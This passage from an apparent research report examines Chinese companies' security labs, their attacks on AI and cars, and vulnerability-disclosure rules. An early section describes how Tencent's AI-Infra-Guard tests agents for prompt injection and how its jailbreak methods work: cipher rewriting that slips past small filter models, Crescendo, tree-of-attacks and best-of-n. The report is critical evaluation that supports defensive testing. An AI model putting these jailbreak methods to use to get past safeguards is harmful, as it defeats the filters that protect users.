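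The code word is clever because it replaces a language model's judgment with a simple search of the reply. However, it proves only that the agent opened the page, which is normal for an agent whose job is to read web pages. The danger lies in pages that the agent can reach but the attacker can't, such as those on the company's internal network. A code word on a public page doesn't test whether the agent would open those.

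The test for indirect injection has a similar problem. In a real attack, the hidden instruction arrives in an email or a web page that the agent fetches. The tester instead puts the "document" and the request to summarize it in the same message. An agent that sensibly follows instructions from users more readily than those in web pages might fail this test but resist the real attack. An agent might also pass the test but follow instructions hidden in a web page, if its developers check users' messages but not the pages it fetches.

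### Measuring how often a model refuses

The last part of AI-Infra-Guard tests the model alone for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a request it should refuse. The program takes harmful requests from sixteen datasets, changes them with one or more of its roughly 26 attack methods, and sends them to the model. A second model judges the answers, and a third helps write the attacks.

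Some methods, in about seventy variants, use fixed rules to rewrite the request in a cipher or an unusual script. They may work because developers mainly train models to refuse requests written in plain language. Companies also often put a small, cheap model in front of the large one as a filter, which Tencent Zhuque Lab compares to having a primary school pupil supervise a doctoral student. The large model may understand an encoded request that the filter took for nonsense and let through.

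Other methods take several turns. "Crescendo" starts with an innocent topic and gradually moves toward the harmful one. If the model refuses, the attack goes back to an earlier point in the conversation and continues differently. "Tree-of-attacks" follows several lines of attack at once and develops the most promising. "Best-of-*n*" keeps sending slightly scrambled versions of one request until the model answers one.

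Yang and colleagues regard the resulting success rate as comparable between models, but it is comparable only if the number of attempts and the judge are the same. Suppose an attack makes 100 attempts at each request, and the judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as dangerous. If the errors are independent, a model that never gives a dangerous answer would still appear to fail on about 63% of the requests (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

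The choice of datasets also affects the overall success rate. Together the datasets contain about 7,250 requests, but the two largest supply 5,330 of them, or 74%. The set on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has 116. If a model failed on all 116, the attackers' overall success rate would rise by only 1.6 percentage points.

The lab's harness extends DeepTeam, an open-source program, and the best-known attack methods come from published research. The lab does not claim to have invented these attacks.

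### What the evaluation measured

The numbers of rules and attack methods "describe scope, not effectiveness", as Yang and colleagues write of their infrastructure rules. They measure effectiveness only for the skill scanner, using the lab's own benchmark, SkillTrustBench. It contains 5,520 cases selected from 62,652 skills in online marketplaces and covers nine kinds of threat. They kept the scanner's instructions the same and changed the language model that carried them out.

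| Language model | Unsafe skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.7% | 6.6% | 0.985 |
| GLM 5.1 | 99.7% | 7.2% | 0.984 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4% | 1.2% | 0.979 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 96.7% | 2.4% | 0.978 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.2% | 3.0% | 0.974 |
| Hy3 Preview | 95.6% | 3.0% | 0.971 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 94.9% | 5.4% | 0.962 |
| Mimo v2.5 | 94.9% | 6.6% | 0.960 |
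| GPT 5.5 | 99.0% | 18.7% | 0.957 |

The F1 score combines precision *P*, the share of warnings that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of unsafe skills that the scanner catches:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The paper calls its version "loose" without defining the word. It may mean that both "suspicious" and "malicious" labels count as warnings.

These are good results, but the test was probably smaller than the benchmark's size suggests. All the published rates fit a test on 390 unsafe and 166 harmless skills. That makes 556, about a tenth of the benchmark's 5,520 cases, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If these counts are right, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM 5.1 each missed one unsafe skill, and first and second place differ by one false alarm.

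The rates also imply that about 70% of the skills in the test were unsafe. The share in a marketplace is presumably much lower, so a larger share of the scanner's warnings would be wrong there. If 200 of 10,000 skills were unsafe, the scanner with Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about 199 of them but also flag about 650 harmless ones, so more than three quarters of its warnings would be wrong. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it would catch about 193 and flag about 118 harmless ones. A marketplace that has people check every warning might well prefer Gemini 3.5 Flash, even though it placed third in the test.

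The same lab built the scanner and the benchmark, and the paper doesn't explain how the lab decided which skills were unsafe. The lab also uses the scanner's mistakes to improve the scanner's instructions. This is sensible engineering, but if any of those mistakes came from SkillTrustBench, the scores will overstate how well the scanner works on skills it has never seen.

Yang and colleagues conclude from the table that a better language model improves detection without any change to the instructions. The figures support this, but they don't show how much the scanner itself contributes, because the researchers didn't check the same skills with a language model alone or with another company's scanner. They also didn't test the scanner against attackers who know how it works, although anyone can download AI-Infra-Guard and revise a malicious skill until it passes.

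The paper gives no detection rates for version matching, MCP audits or conversations with agents. It compares the program with other open-source tools only by listing features. AI-Infra-Guard has a tick in all nine columns, and no other tool has more than three. The lab chose the columns, but the comparison isn't consistently unfair to competitors. It lists Microsoft's PyRIT as fully covering agent behaviour, although the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* points out that PyRIT doesn't run real agents or their tools.

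### Flaws in other companies' AI software

The flaws the lab found in other developers' products are better evidence of its skill, because those developers had to accept the findings. One was in vLLM, a program that many companies use to run language models. When vLLM spread its work over several machines, one optional component exchanged messages in pickle, a Python format that can carry code as well as data. An attacker who could connect to this component could take over the server.

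vLLM's developers had meant its PyNcclPipe communication service to be reachable only from a private network. But PyTorch, the framework vLLM is built on, accepted connections from every network the machine was on, whatever address the user had set. PyTorch's developers said this was intentional, so vLLM's developers worked around it in version 0.8.5, according to their advisory, reproduced in OSV's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via PyNcclPipe Communication Service*. The advisory credits Zhuque Lab and two others, who had all reported the flaw independently.

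The flaw's severity ratings in OSV correspond to a score of 9.8 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* rates it only "Moderate", because an attack depends on how the customer has set up the network. The flaw affects only servers that use this component with one of vLLM's engines, so a scanner that checks only the version number would also flag unaffected servers.

Apart from the product, nothing about this flaw is specific to AI. A more unusual flaw affected Langflow, a tool for building agents, which has an assistant that writes Python components for the user. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33873*, Langflow versions before 1.9.0 checked each new component by running its code on the server. An attacker who could use the assistant and influence what the model wrote could therefore run any program there.

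The product made the old mistake of running untrusted code, but this code came from its own language model, which developers may be inclined to trust. The advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-V8HW-MH8C-JXFC*, credits a researcher at Zhuque Lab. It recommends treating everything a model writes as untrusted, asking for approval before running it, and keeping it away from the main server. Training the model to refuse malicious requests might make the attack harder, but the reliable fix is in the code around the model.

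The lab's findings in OpenClaw are similar. One concerns a list of settings that the agent must not pass on when it runs a command, because an attacker could use them to start another program. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Security Advisories* reports that the list left out four such settings. Incomplete blocklists are a familiar problem in web security, but they matter more in an agent, which runs commands all day and may take instructions from a stranger's web page.

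Tencent Zhuque Lab says it has disclosed 74 flaws in 23 products. Nine of the 20 it dates between August 2025 and March 2026 are in AI software, including two Nvidia products. The other eleven are in the Linux kernel, the Firefox browser and a cryptography library, the kind of targets that Tencent's older labs attacked before anyone there worked on AI.

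## What the companies paid for: staff and research topics

Tencent's Zhuque Lab found flaws in the Linux kernel as well as in AI agents, so it evidently employs people with conventional hacking skills. Alibaba's contests came from a group with a background in machine learning. Each company tended to hire people who suited its business. The business may also have influenced what they attacked, but this is harder to establish because there were often other good reasons to choose the same target.

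### Hiring through contests

Tencent and Baidu got to know young hackers through capture-the-flag contests, in which teams solve security puzzles or break into one another's computers to steal a hidden piece of data. The best-known contest takes place at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. In 2013 Blue Lotus, a team founded by three professors at Tsinghua University, became the first Chinese team to reach its final. According to Benincasa, large companies then sponsored the best student teams, took over winning ones and offered recruits attractive benefits.

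Baidu sponsored Blue Lotus and started a contest with it that drew more than 2,500 people. Ma Jie, then head of Baidu's security division, brought DEF CON to Beijing in 2018 and 2019. In 2017 a team from Tencent's Keen Lab joined student teams from Shanghai Jiao Tong, Fudan and Zhejiang universities. The combined team came third at DEF CON that year and won in 2020. Competing with students lets a company see how they work under pressure long before it offers them a job, although the contest results don't show how many took one.

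Recruiters had many hacking contests to choose from. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, analysed more than 120 held in China since 2004. It notes that students can use the contests to spot more capable classmates. Employers can also use them to spot capable students.

The prize money meant little to the companies. Tencent's teams won $350,000 at Pwn2Own in 2017, while the company's yearly revenue had passed $82 billion by 2023. The prize money meant more to the researchers, some of whom complained that they had to share their winnings from the Tianfu Cup with the rest of their organization, including their superiors. The Tianfu Cup is a Chinese contest that began after Beijing barred the researchers from contests abroad.

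Alibaba's contests attracted people with different skills. In 2019 it invited teams to attack and defend image classifiers, and more than 1,000 registered, according to BestHub's *How Adversarial Attacks Threaten AI*. A contestant could do well without ever having found a software flaw. In its proposal for the contest, Alibaba wrote that its TianChi platform had attracted 250,000 contestants from 93 countries and regions. Qilong Zhang, the Alibaba intern on a winning team in 2021, may already have been working at the company when he entered.

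### Researchers from universities and other companies

The two researchers at American universities who co-wrote Qihoo 360's 2017 paper on bugs in AI frameworks later worked with Baidu, Qihoo's competitor in search. Weilin Xu was on Baidu X-Lab's team at Black Hat in 2018, and Kang Li had moved to Baidu by 2021.

Xu may have been a student rather than a permanent employee. On their team slide, Zhong and colleagues put "Dr." before the names of Tao Wei, Yunhan Jia and Zhenyu Zhong but not before Xu's. Wei was Baidu's chief security scientist. Jia was later the first author of X-Lab's attack on object tracking and its attack on several Google services at once.

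The same slide shows that X-Lab worked on AI attacks alongside ordinary security projects. Of the six projects it lists, only AdvBox, the toolbox for adversarial examples, is about attacking AI. The others include software for writing programs in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, and running them in a protected part of an Intel processor. X-Lab was therefore attacking AI models while also trying to eliminate the kind of bug that Keen Lab exploited.

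X-Lab also worked with people it did not employ, such as Qi Alfred Chen, a university researcher who helped with the tracking attack and later co-wrote the study in which similar attacks mostly failed on production cars. An outside partner can publish a result that makes the company's earlier research look less alarming, which an employee might hesitate to do.

The organizers of Alibaba's 2019 contest had backgrounds much closer to the company's daily business. Yuan He had managed research on document analysis at Fujitsu and by then worked on Alibaba's system for finding forbidden content. Hui Xue had more than eight years of industry experience in computer vision, language processing and fraud prevention, and led over 50 engineers and scientists who built AI for Alibaba's security department. Most of the team presumably built filters and fraud detectors rather than attacks.

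### When a few people leave

The companies' conventional hacking depended on very few people. Yuki Chen, a Windows specialist whose real name is Chen Xuebin, accounted for 68% of the vulnerabilities that Qihoo 360's Vulcan team reported to Microsoft between 2017 and 2020. Zheng Wenbin, Vulcan's founder and Qihoo's former chief technology officer, then started Cyber Kunlun. Several of the team followed him in January 2021, and Chen became the new company's chief technology officer. Vulcan's reports to Microsoft fell sharply while Cyber Kunlun's rose, and Chen accounted for 62% of Cyber Kunlun's reports.

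Benincasa found the same pattern when Han Zinuo left Qihoo 360 for the phone maker Oppo in 2020. Qihoo's reports to Google's Android programme dropped and Oppo's increased. In War on the Rocks, Benincasa describes China's elite vulnerability researchers as a relatively small pool. Tencent also reported fewer flaws to Google and Microsoft after 2020. He attributes the overall shift to a combination of job changes and American sanctions, but the sanctions of May 2020 targeted Qihoo 360, so they explain Tencent's decline less well.

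Qihoo 360 could not easily replace Chen, but people who can create adversarial examples seem to be easier to replace. In Alibaba's white-box contest, the six best teams had almost the same score, and one of them got most of its improvement from a published method. The contest may exaggerate how similar the teams were, since it gave them all the same task and computing budget. But a company that lost its best attacker of image classifiers could probably find a replacement among the contestants.

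Because their skills were scarce, researchers could also refuse work more easily, though doing so still carried risk. The well-known hacker He Qidan reportedly lost his job at Pinduoduo, an Alibaba competitor, for refusing to take part in illicit activities for the company. Prominent members of the Chinese security community publicly supported him.

### Tencent and the carmakers

Tencent owned shares in Tesla when Keen Lab published its attacks on Autopilot. In 2019, Electrek's *Hackers show how Tesla Autopilot can be tricked* described the lab as a group backed by "Tesla investor Tencent". The order of events doesn't support the conclusion that Tencent had its investment tested.

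| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Two Zhejiang University students take control of a Tesla Model S's locks, horn and headlights at a conference sponsored by Qihoo 360 |
| September 2016 | Keen Lab announces its first remote attack on a Model S |
| March 2017 | Tencent discloses that it has bought about 5% of Tesla |
| 2018 | BMW gives Keen Lab a research award; Tesla lists Qihoo 360's Unicorn team in its hall of fame for security researchers |
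| 2019 | Keen Lab publishes its attacks on Autopilot |
| March 2020 | Toyota publicly acknowledges Keen Lab's work |
| May 2021 | Keen Lab publishes its study of Mercedes-Benz cars |

Keen Lab chose Tesla at least six months before Tencent disclosed its stake. The students had chosen it two years before that, and the Unicorn team worked for a company with no known stake in Tesla. A Model S was a good target because it was famous and its dashboard browser used software that Keen Team already knew from Pwn2Own. The stake may still have made it easier for the lab to continue. Tencent evidently didn't mind the lab embarrassing a company it partly owned, and it had a financial reason to want the flaws fixed.

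The lab's work for other carmakers looks more like a business. BMW announced plans for more joint research when it gave the lab its award. The lab also spent eight months auditing code with Mercedes-Benz and found several serious vulnerabilities, four of which could have let an attacker run code remotely. Benincasa doesn't report what the carmakers paid, if anything. The public attacks on Tesla were good advertising for such services because they proved that the lab could reach a car's steering through a web page.

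Cause and effect may therefore run the other way from what the stake suggests. Hackers chose a car because it was interesting, their success attracted carmakers, and the carmakers' interest gave Tencent a reason to keep paying for research on cars. Keen Team had shown an interest in smart devices before Tencent took it over, founding GeekPwn, a contest for hacking them, in 2014. Most of the companies it invited refused to take part because they feared for their reputations, and some tried to disrupt the first event.

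### Phones that approve payments

Tencent had a more direct interest in whether phones recognize their owners. It runs WeChat Pay, which shares almost the whole Chinese market for mobile payments with Alipay, owned by Alibaba's former subsidiary Ant Group. A fingerprint or a face can approve a payment as well as unlock the screen, so a thief who fools the phone may be able to empty the owner's account.

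At Black Hat in 2019, researchers from Xuanwu Lab showed that they could unlock a sleeping person's iPhone by putting a pair of glasses on the person's face. The phone mistook pieces of black and white tape on the lenses for open eyes. The researchers then used the phone to transfer money. They had used a physical object to fool the phone's perception, but they found the weakness by studying how the phone checks that a person is awake, not by calculating a pattern from the model's gradients.

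The lab's fingerprint research relied more on a traditional hacking idea. Benincasa cites *InfinityGauntlet*, a 2023 paper by the lab's head, Yu Yang, and his colleague Yu Chen. It describes a brute-force attack, in which the attacker tries fingerprints until the phone accepts one. Phones normally allow only a few failed attempts, so the attacker first has to get around this limit.

Limiting the number of attempts greatly reduces an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a sensor has a 1 in 50,000 chance of accepting a stranger's fingerprint on each independent attempt. The attacker's chance of getting in is about 0.01% with five attempts and about 63% with 50,000. The researchers found flaws that allowed unlimited attempts, so they could break in even though the fingerprint recognition had not become less accurate. A better recognition model would slow such an attack, but stopping it requires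 fixing the counter that limits attempts.

This research suits Tencent's payment business well, but the lab had specialized in mobile devices anyway. Ant Group depends on mobile payments at least as much as Tencent does, yet in 2022 it described the work of its best-known lab, Lightyear, as automated bug hunting and the security of browsers, databases and virtual machines. Ant's other labs may have studied fingerprints, but a company's interest in payments did not automatically make biometrics a priority for its best hackers.

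### Driving and cloud services at Baidu, fraud at Alibaba

Baidu was developing self-driving cars and selling image recognition, and X-Lab attacked both kinds of system. But many university researchers with no such products were also trying to hide stop signs from detectors. X-Lab's first driving attack used YOLOv3, a popular public model. Zhong and colleagues began their talk with accidents involving other companies' cars, including one that had driven into the back of a fire truck. They declined to comment on vulnerabilities in existing driving systems, which would have included Baidu's.

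The later attack on tracking is better evidence that Baidu's business influenced the research. Most researchers were still attacking detectors in single images. X-Lab asked how the rest of the car's software would respond to a wrong detection, and chose a tracking method that Baidu's Apollo system used. Researchers who work near a driving team are more likely to think of this question and can easily get an answer from the team.

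X-Lab's main cloud experiments targeted other companies' services rather than Baidu's. Baidu could have used these services' weaknesses to improve its own filters, but the results also made its competitors look bad. If X-Lab ran the same tests on Baidu's service, the company had good reason not to publish the results, so the published targets are weak evidence of what the lab worked on internally.

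The match between business and research topic is clearest at Alibaba. Its 2019 contest used 110,000 product pictures in 110 categories, and the company wrote that no earlier contest of this kind had used images from online shopping. One organizer worked on content moderation, and another had a background in fraud prevention. Alibaba's adversarial captchas also served its business directly.

Even at Alibaba, the research only partly matched the business. Its 2021 contests used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the standard image datasets in university research, rather than product photos. The sound attack on gyroscopes also had little to do with the problem of fake orders.

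### Did business interests choose the topics?

Academic fashion explains much of this work. In *Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, a talk for Alibaba Security, Pang counted 961 papers on adversarial examples with "attack" in the title and 332 with "defense" or "defend". Researchers who wanted to publish at a machine learning conference could see what others were doing and compare results with theirs. This explains the use of YOLO, ImageNet and many cat images better than any business plan does.

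Skill and available hardware explain Keen Lab's work on Tesla better than fashion does. The lab spent years on a closed system that nobody else could easily test, which is a poor way to produce comparable results. But it knew how to get into the car, anyone could buy one, and the Autopilot computer's software turned out to be unencrypted. Alibaba's sound attack also depended on available hardware, namely cheap parts and ordinary consumer devices.

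The desire for publicity probably affected all the labs, but it is hard to measure because companies published the research they wanted people to see. Yu Yang estimated that most of Xuanwu Lab's work directly served Tencent, which suggests how misleading the published research could be. If a lab publishes a spectacular attack on a car and keeps ten tests of its own payment system private, an outsider will think it cares mainly about cars.

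Business interests therefore seem to have influenced the field of research and the hiring more than the specific targets. Alibaba hired specialists in fraud and images, and much of their research was on those subjects. Tencent hired hackers who could break into many kinds of systems and apparently let them choose their targets. The strongest evidence that business interests influenced the choice of topic is Alibaba's use of its own shop pictures. Tencent's stake in Tesla is the weakest evidence, because Tencent acquired it too late to explain the first attack.

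### Hackers and an AI that finds bugs

By 2026, AI companies wanted the same people to help language models find software flaws. Zhipu (Z.ai) is a Beijing company that grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University. It had invested systematically in AI for security research since September 2025, according to *顶级白帽跳槽智谱，用AI挖微软漏洞，微软还得说谢谢* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. The company announced its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

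Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reported that Zhipu trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. But the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes this ability as "emergent" and says it "developed faster than we expected". Both accounts can be true if Zhipu set out to make the model better at finding bugs and it improved much more than planned.

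Outside teams helped Zhipu test the model, including Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, Cyber Kunlun and the security research company DarkNavy, as ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals in Cybersecurity* (2026) reported. NSFOCUS, Yu Yang's former employer, also helped. The partners attacked the model to test its safety and used it on real software. Zhipu reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

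The contest veterans probably didn't find most of these flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* examined Zhipu's public register on 18 August and found that one company, Clouditera, had submitted 1,364 of them, or 56%, and a laboratory at Tsinghua another 325. All the other partners, including Xuanwu Lab and Cyber Kunlun, submitted the remaining 747. Those may still include some of the more important flaws, since the count doesn't distinguish a minor bug from one that lets an attacker take over a phone.

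Reports also differ on how serious the flaws are. SC Media describes 1,097 as "medium-to-high severity", while 爱范儿 and noze count that number as critical or high. The noze figure is more likely to be right because it comes from the register. ChinaTechNews calls all 2,436 verified, but 爱范儿 says they had gone through preliminary screening and deduplication. When noze read the register, Zhipu had disclosed the details of only 53, about 2%, so outsiders could check very few.

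Experienced hackers are useful here because turning a suspicious piece of code into an exploit requires deciding whether an attacker can reach it and how to combine it with other flaws. GLM-5.3 was weaker at this than the best American models. In a six-hour test on ExploitGym, a set of 869 attack-development tasks, it completed 130, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 247, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The previous version, GLM-5.2, had completed only 39.

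Developing exploits is already becoming much cheaper. In September, Anthropic tested a smaller version of GLM-5.3 on a known browser flaw. 爱范儿 reports that the model worked for about eight hours and developed a complex chain of exploits. A researcher spent 20 minutes supervising it, and the model cost about $20.40 to use. Keen Team needed two months to prepare its attacks on Safari and Flash in 2014, but it had to find the flaws first, so the comparison favors the model. Still, a company that needs less of a hacker's time per exploit can attempt many more.

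Yuki Chen, who had left Cyber Kunlun and become an independent researcher, joined Zhipu in October 2026. Before joining, he used Zhipu's GLM to find 23 vulnerabilities in Windows, which Microsoft confirmed, according to VnExpress' *'Ngôi sao' hacker Trung Quốc gia nhập Z.AI* (2026). Between 2021 and 2023, all Chinese researchers together reported an average of 22 vulnerabilities a month to Microsoft. Chen may have spent much longer than a month finding his 23, so this comparison doesn't establish how much faster the model made him.

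It is also unclear how much of the work the model did. Microsoft credited "Yuki Chen using GLM from z.ai" without explaining what each contributed. Chen was already one of the world's best at finding Windows flaws. 爱范儿 writes that he had topped Microsoft's annual ranking of researchers five times, while VnExpress places him in the top ten in five different years. A less experienced researcher with the same model might have found far fewer flaws or reported many that were not real.

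Zhipu confirmed the appointment, but Chen's position there is not publicly known. VnExpress cites a suggestion in *China Daily* that he might lead a safety team. His experience would be useful for that, because people who test the model's safeguards have to recognize when an innocent-looking request for help with a software crash is a step towards an exploit. It would be just as useful for training the model to build better exploits.

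## Who was told about the flaws

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the maker first and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix it. Keen Lab mostly worked this way with Tesla. Since 2018, Chinese rules have also given the state early knowledge of many flaws. Adversarial examples fit coordinated disclosure badly in any country, because the maker may have nothing to patch.

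### How the labs published

Tencent Keen Security Lab calls its practice "Responsible Disclosure", an older name for roughly what is now called coordinated disclosure. It reported the vulnerabilities and the full attack chain to Tesla. It usually published in two steps, starting with a video or a summary.

| Target | Announcement | Technical details |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, first remote attack | September 2016 | July 2017 |
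| Tesla, second remote attack | July 2017 | August 2018 |
| BMW | May 2018 | August 2019 |
| Tesla Autopilot | March 2019 | March 2019 |
| Toyota (Lexus NX300) | March 2020 | Planned for 2021 |

The BMW summary described 14 flaws but left out what an attacker would need to exploit them. The lab presented the rest more than a year later with BMW engineers, and it planned a similar delay for the Lexus. Tesla could update its cars remotely within days, but other carmakers still relied partly on visits to dealers, so a published exploit would probably have stayed dangerous to their cars for longer. BMW was also planning more joint research with the lab, which gave the lab another reason to wait.

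The lab published all its Autopilot findings at once. This was reasonable for the steering attack, because Tesla had closed the way into the computer in 2018. But Tesla had announced no fix for the attacks on the wipers or lane recognition.

Baidu's X-Lab had nobody to notify about its driving talk, which described an attack on the public model YOLOv3. A company that had built a product on YOLOv3 would have learned of the attack at the same time as everyone else. In their written disclaimer about commercial systems, Zhong and colleagues also called all their results proofs of concept. The disclaimer kept the lab out of a dispute with any carmaker, including its own employer. It did not apply to the lab's cloud experiments, in which the researchers named the commercial services they targeted.

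### Why adversarial examples fit the process badly

Coordinated disclosure works best if the maker can confirm a flaw, repair it and tell users which version is safe. The TensorFlow flaws that Tencent's Blade team reported met these conditions, but the weakness that let stickers lead a Tesla into the oncoming lane did not.

It is hard to decide how long to wait before publishing an attack. Retraining a network on pictures of the stickers might stop those stickers, but the next search could find others. The public may never hear of the problem if a researcher waits for a complete fix, but publishing without one gives attackers a method that users have no remedy for. Keen Lab took a middle course, describing the sticker attack in 2019 but not how it had chosen the size and position of the marks, which its researchers explained two years later.

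The maker can also accept the experiment but deny that it reveals a flaw. Tesla did this when it said the television attack was neither a safety nor a security issue. There is no crash or stolen password to settle such an argument, and Keen Lab had not measured how often its attacks would work.

A flaw often gets no number in the CVE catalogue when there is no agreement that it exists. The University of Maryland group had already found that bugs causing only wrong answers received no number, even when the cause was an ordinary programming error. Companies use these numbers to decide what to update, and a version scanner such as the one in Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard can't warn about a weakness that nobody has listed.

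Some of the flaws can still be fixed. Tesla could, for example, add the missing check for lanes that lead to the wrong side of the road, even if stickers could still fool the network. A report of that missing check would fit the usual process for reporting flaws much better than a report that the network is easy to fool.

### The 2018 notice and the Tianfu Cup

Chinese teams stopped competing in Pwn2Own in 2018. The year before, just after Qihoo 360's team won the contest, the company's founder, Zhou Hongyi, publicly argued that vulnerabilities found by Chinese experts should stay in China, Insurance Journal reported.

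According to *Capture the (red) flag* (Cary and Benincasa, 2024), the written rule followed in June 2018, when the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and China's internet regulator issued a notice on hacking contests. They reminded hackers to apply to the ministry before travelling to contests abroad. Formally, the rule only requires permission, but it has worked as a ban at Pwn2Own. The notice also told contest organizers to pass vulnerabilities to "public security and other relevant departments", and it prohibited large prizes.

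The new Tianfu Cup in Chengdu did not follow the last point. At the first contest, in November 2018, Zhao Qixun of Qihoo 360 won $200,000 for breaking into an iPhone. Joint teams of Tencent and two research institutions came second and third, and a team from Tencent's Xuanwu Lab came second in 2019. Baidu and Alibaba were among the sponsors.

Tencent's teams did not enter in 2020. People familiar with the matter suggested to Benincasa that the company had discouraged its employees from doing so, but he could not establish why. Tencent was not a major sponsor either.

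Chinese contests differ from Pwn2Own mainly in who receives the exploits. Pwn2Own's organizers give them to the products' makers. Under the 2018 notice, Chinese contests must also give them to the authorities, who may have them before the maker has a patch. Foreign makers also lost some free testing. In 2022 and 2023, nobody at Pwn2Own tried to hack an iPhone or a Google Pixel, which ended a 15-year run of attacks on Apple products. Benincasa attributes this to the absence of the Chinese teams that had specialized in these phones.

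### Supplying the ministry's database

Companies also report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency, through the national vulnerability database it runs, CNNVD. To become one of CNNVD's "technical support units", a company must submit vulnerabilities, and it must submit a certain number every year to remain one. CNNVD ranks these companies in three tiers, largely by how many vulnerabilities they submit.

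Tencent and Ant Group, Alibaba's former subsidiary, are in the top tier. Benincasa does not list Baidu or Alibaba itself there. He describes Tencent's and Ant Group's relationships with the government as more strained than Qihoo 360's, so a high rank doesn't necessarily mean a company is close to the intelligence service.

An Atlantic Council study that Benincasa cites counted 151 support units, which together provided at least 1,955 vulnerabilities, an average of about 13 each. At least 141 of the vulnerabilities, or 7%, are classed as critical in the database, so a company could presumably meet much of its quota with minor bugs. The totals don't show how many came from Keen Lab or Xuanwu Lab, or whether the products' makers already knew of them.

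The American security company Recorded Future found in 2017 and 2018 that the MSS had delayed listing important bugs in the database and altered some details of past entries, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. Recorded Future concluded that the ministry first checked whether critical flaws would be useful for spying.

### What the 2021 rules require

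China issued the Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products (RMSV) on 12 July 2021, and they took effect on 1 September. They are binding, unlike the arrangement with the MSS database. They allow two days for reporting a vulnerability. An earlier draft had allowed five, according to DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form*.

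The duties depend on who has the information. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a commentary by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, lists the duties of each group.

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Maker of the product | Check and fix the flaw, warn users, and report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days |
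| Operator of a network | Check and repair flaws in its own systems promptly |
| Those who find, collect or publish flaws | Obey limits on publication and on sharing abroad |
| Other organizations and individuals | None to report, though the rules encourage it |

*Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021) indicates that the two-day deadline applies to the product's maker, whether it finds the flaw itself or learns of it from someone else. A researcher who finds a flaw in another company's product has no such deadline.

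Many accounts describe a broader duty. Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* states that all discovered vulnerabilities must go to the ministry within two days, and Benincasa applies the deadline to both companies and their researchers. The legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* includes network operators among those bound by the duty. Duan and Xie's reading is closer to the text. A translated extract in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* also uses "encourages" in the article on reports from others. But a lab that depends on the government's goodwill may treat this encouragement as an order.

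The limits on publication do apply to researchers:

- They may not publish a flaw before the maker has taken measures to fix it. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must assess the matter with the maker and report to two ministries, which decide.
- They may not exaggerate the danger, or publish tools made specifically for attacks.
- When they publish a flaw, they must publish a remedy or precaution at the same time.
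- They may not publish during major national events without permission from the Ministry of Public Security.
- They may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker.

The last exception matters because it allows Keen Lab to report a flaw to Tesla. Recorded Future omits it, saying only that the rules prohibit disclosure to foreign entities. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson told Bloomberg that the rules aim to prevent leaks and explicitly support giving the information to makers, including foreign ones.

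The authorities first warn a maker that breaks the rules and order it to correct the violation. If it refuses, or if the consequences are serious, they can fine it 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, roughly $8,000 to $77,000 at the time. Fines for researchers are lower, but the authorities can also close a website or revoke a business licence.

Several of these limits resemble ordinary coordinated disclosure, but the requirement to report flaws early worried foreign experts. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, warned in The Record that a government collecting unpatched flaws creates a store that other attackers could steal.

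The danger grows the longer a maker takes to fix a flaw. Tesla fixed the 2016 flaws within ten days. Under a two-day reporting rule, the ministry would have known about them for about eight days before the fix. If a product took four months to patch, the ministry would know about the flaw for almost all of that time.

### Does a misread lane count as a vulnerability?

If Keen Lab had found the sticker attack in 2022, it could have told Tesla without breaking the RMSV. If the attack counted as a vulnerability and the rules covered Tesla as a supplier in China, Tesla would have had two days to report it to the ministry. The lab could not have published until Tesla had taken measures to fix it. Since Tesla maintained there was nothing to fix, the lab might have had to wait indefinitely or ask the ministries for permission.

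Neither Duan and Xie nor The Record mentions a definition that would settle whether the attack counts under the rules. The best argument for including it is that the rules cover both hardware and software, and that an outsider can use the weakness to make a car do something dangerous. A ministry that wanted to hear about such attacks could easily justify reading the rules broadly.

The rest of the rules fit conventional bugs better than they fit the stickers. They require the maker to verify the flaw, repair it and help users with measures such as software and firmware upgrades. The Cybersecurity Law, on which the rules are based, applies to building, operating, maintaining and using networks, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The stickers change the image a camera captures without touching a network.

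The overflow that let Qihoo 360's researchers take control of an image classifier would almost certainly count as a reportable flaw. The missing check for oncoming lanes probably could too, since Tesla can identify and fix it. It is unclear whether the network's general tendency to detect lines in a few marks would count, or who would report an attack on YOLOv3, which has many users but no single company behind it.

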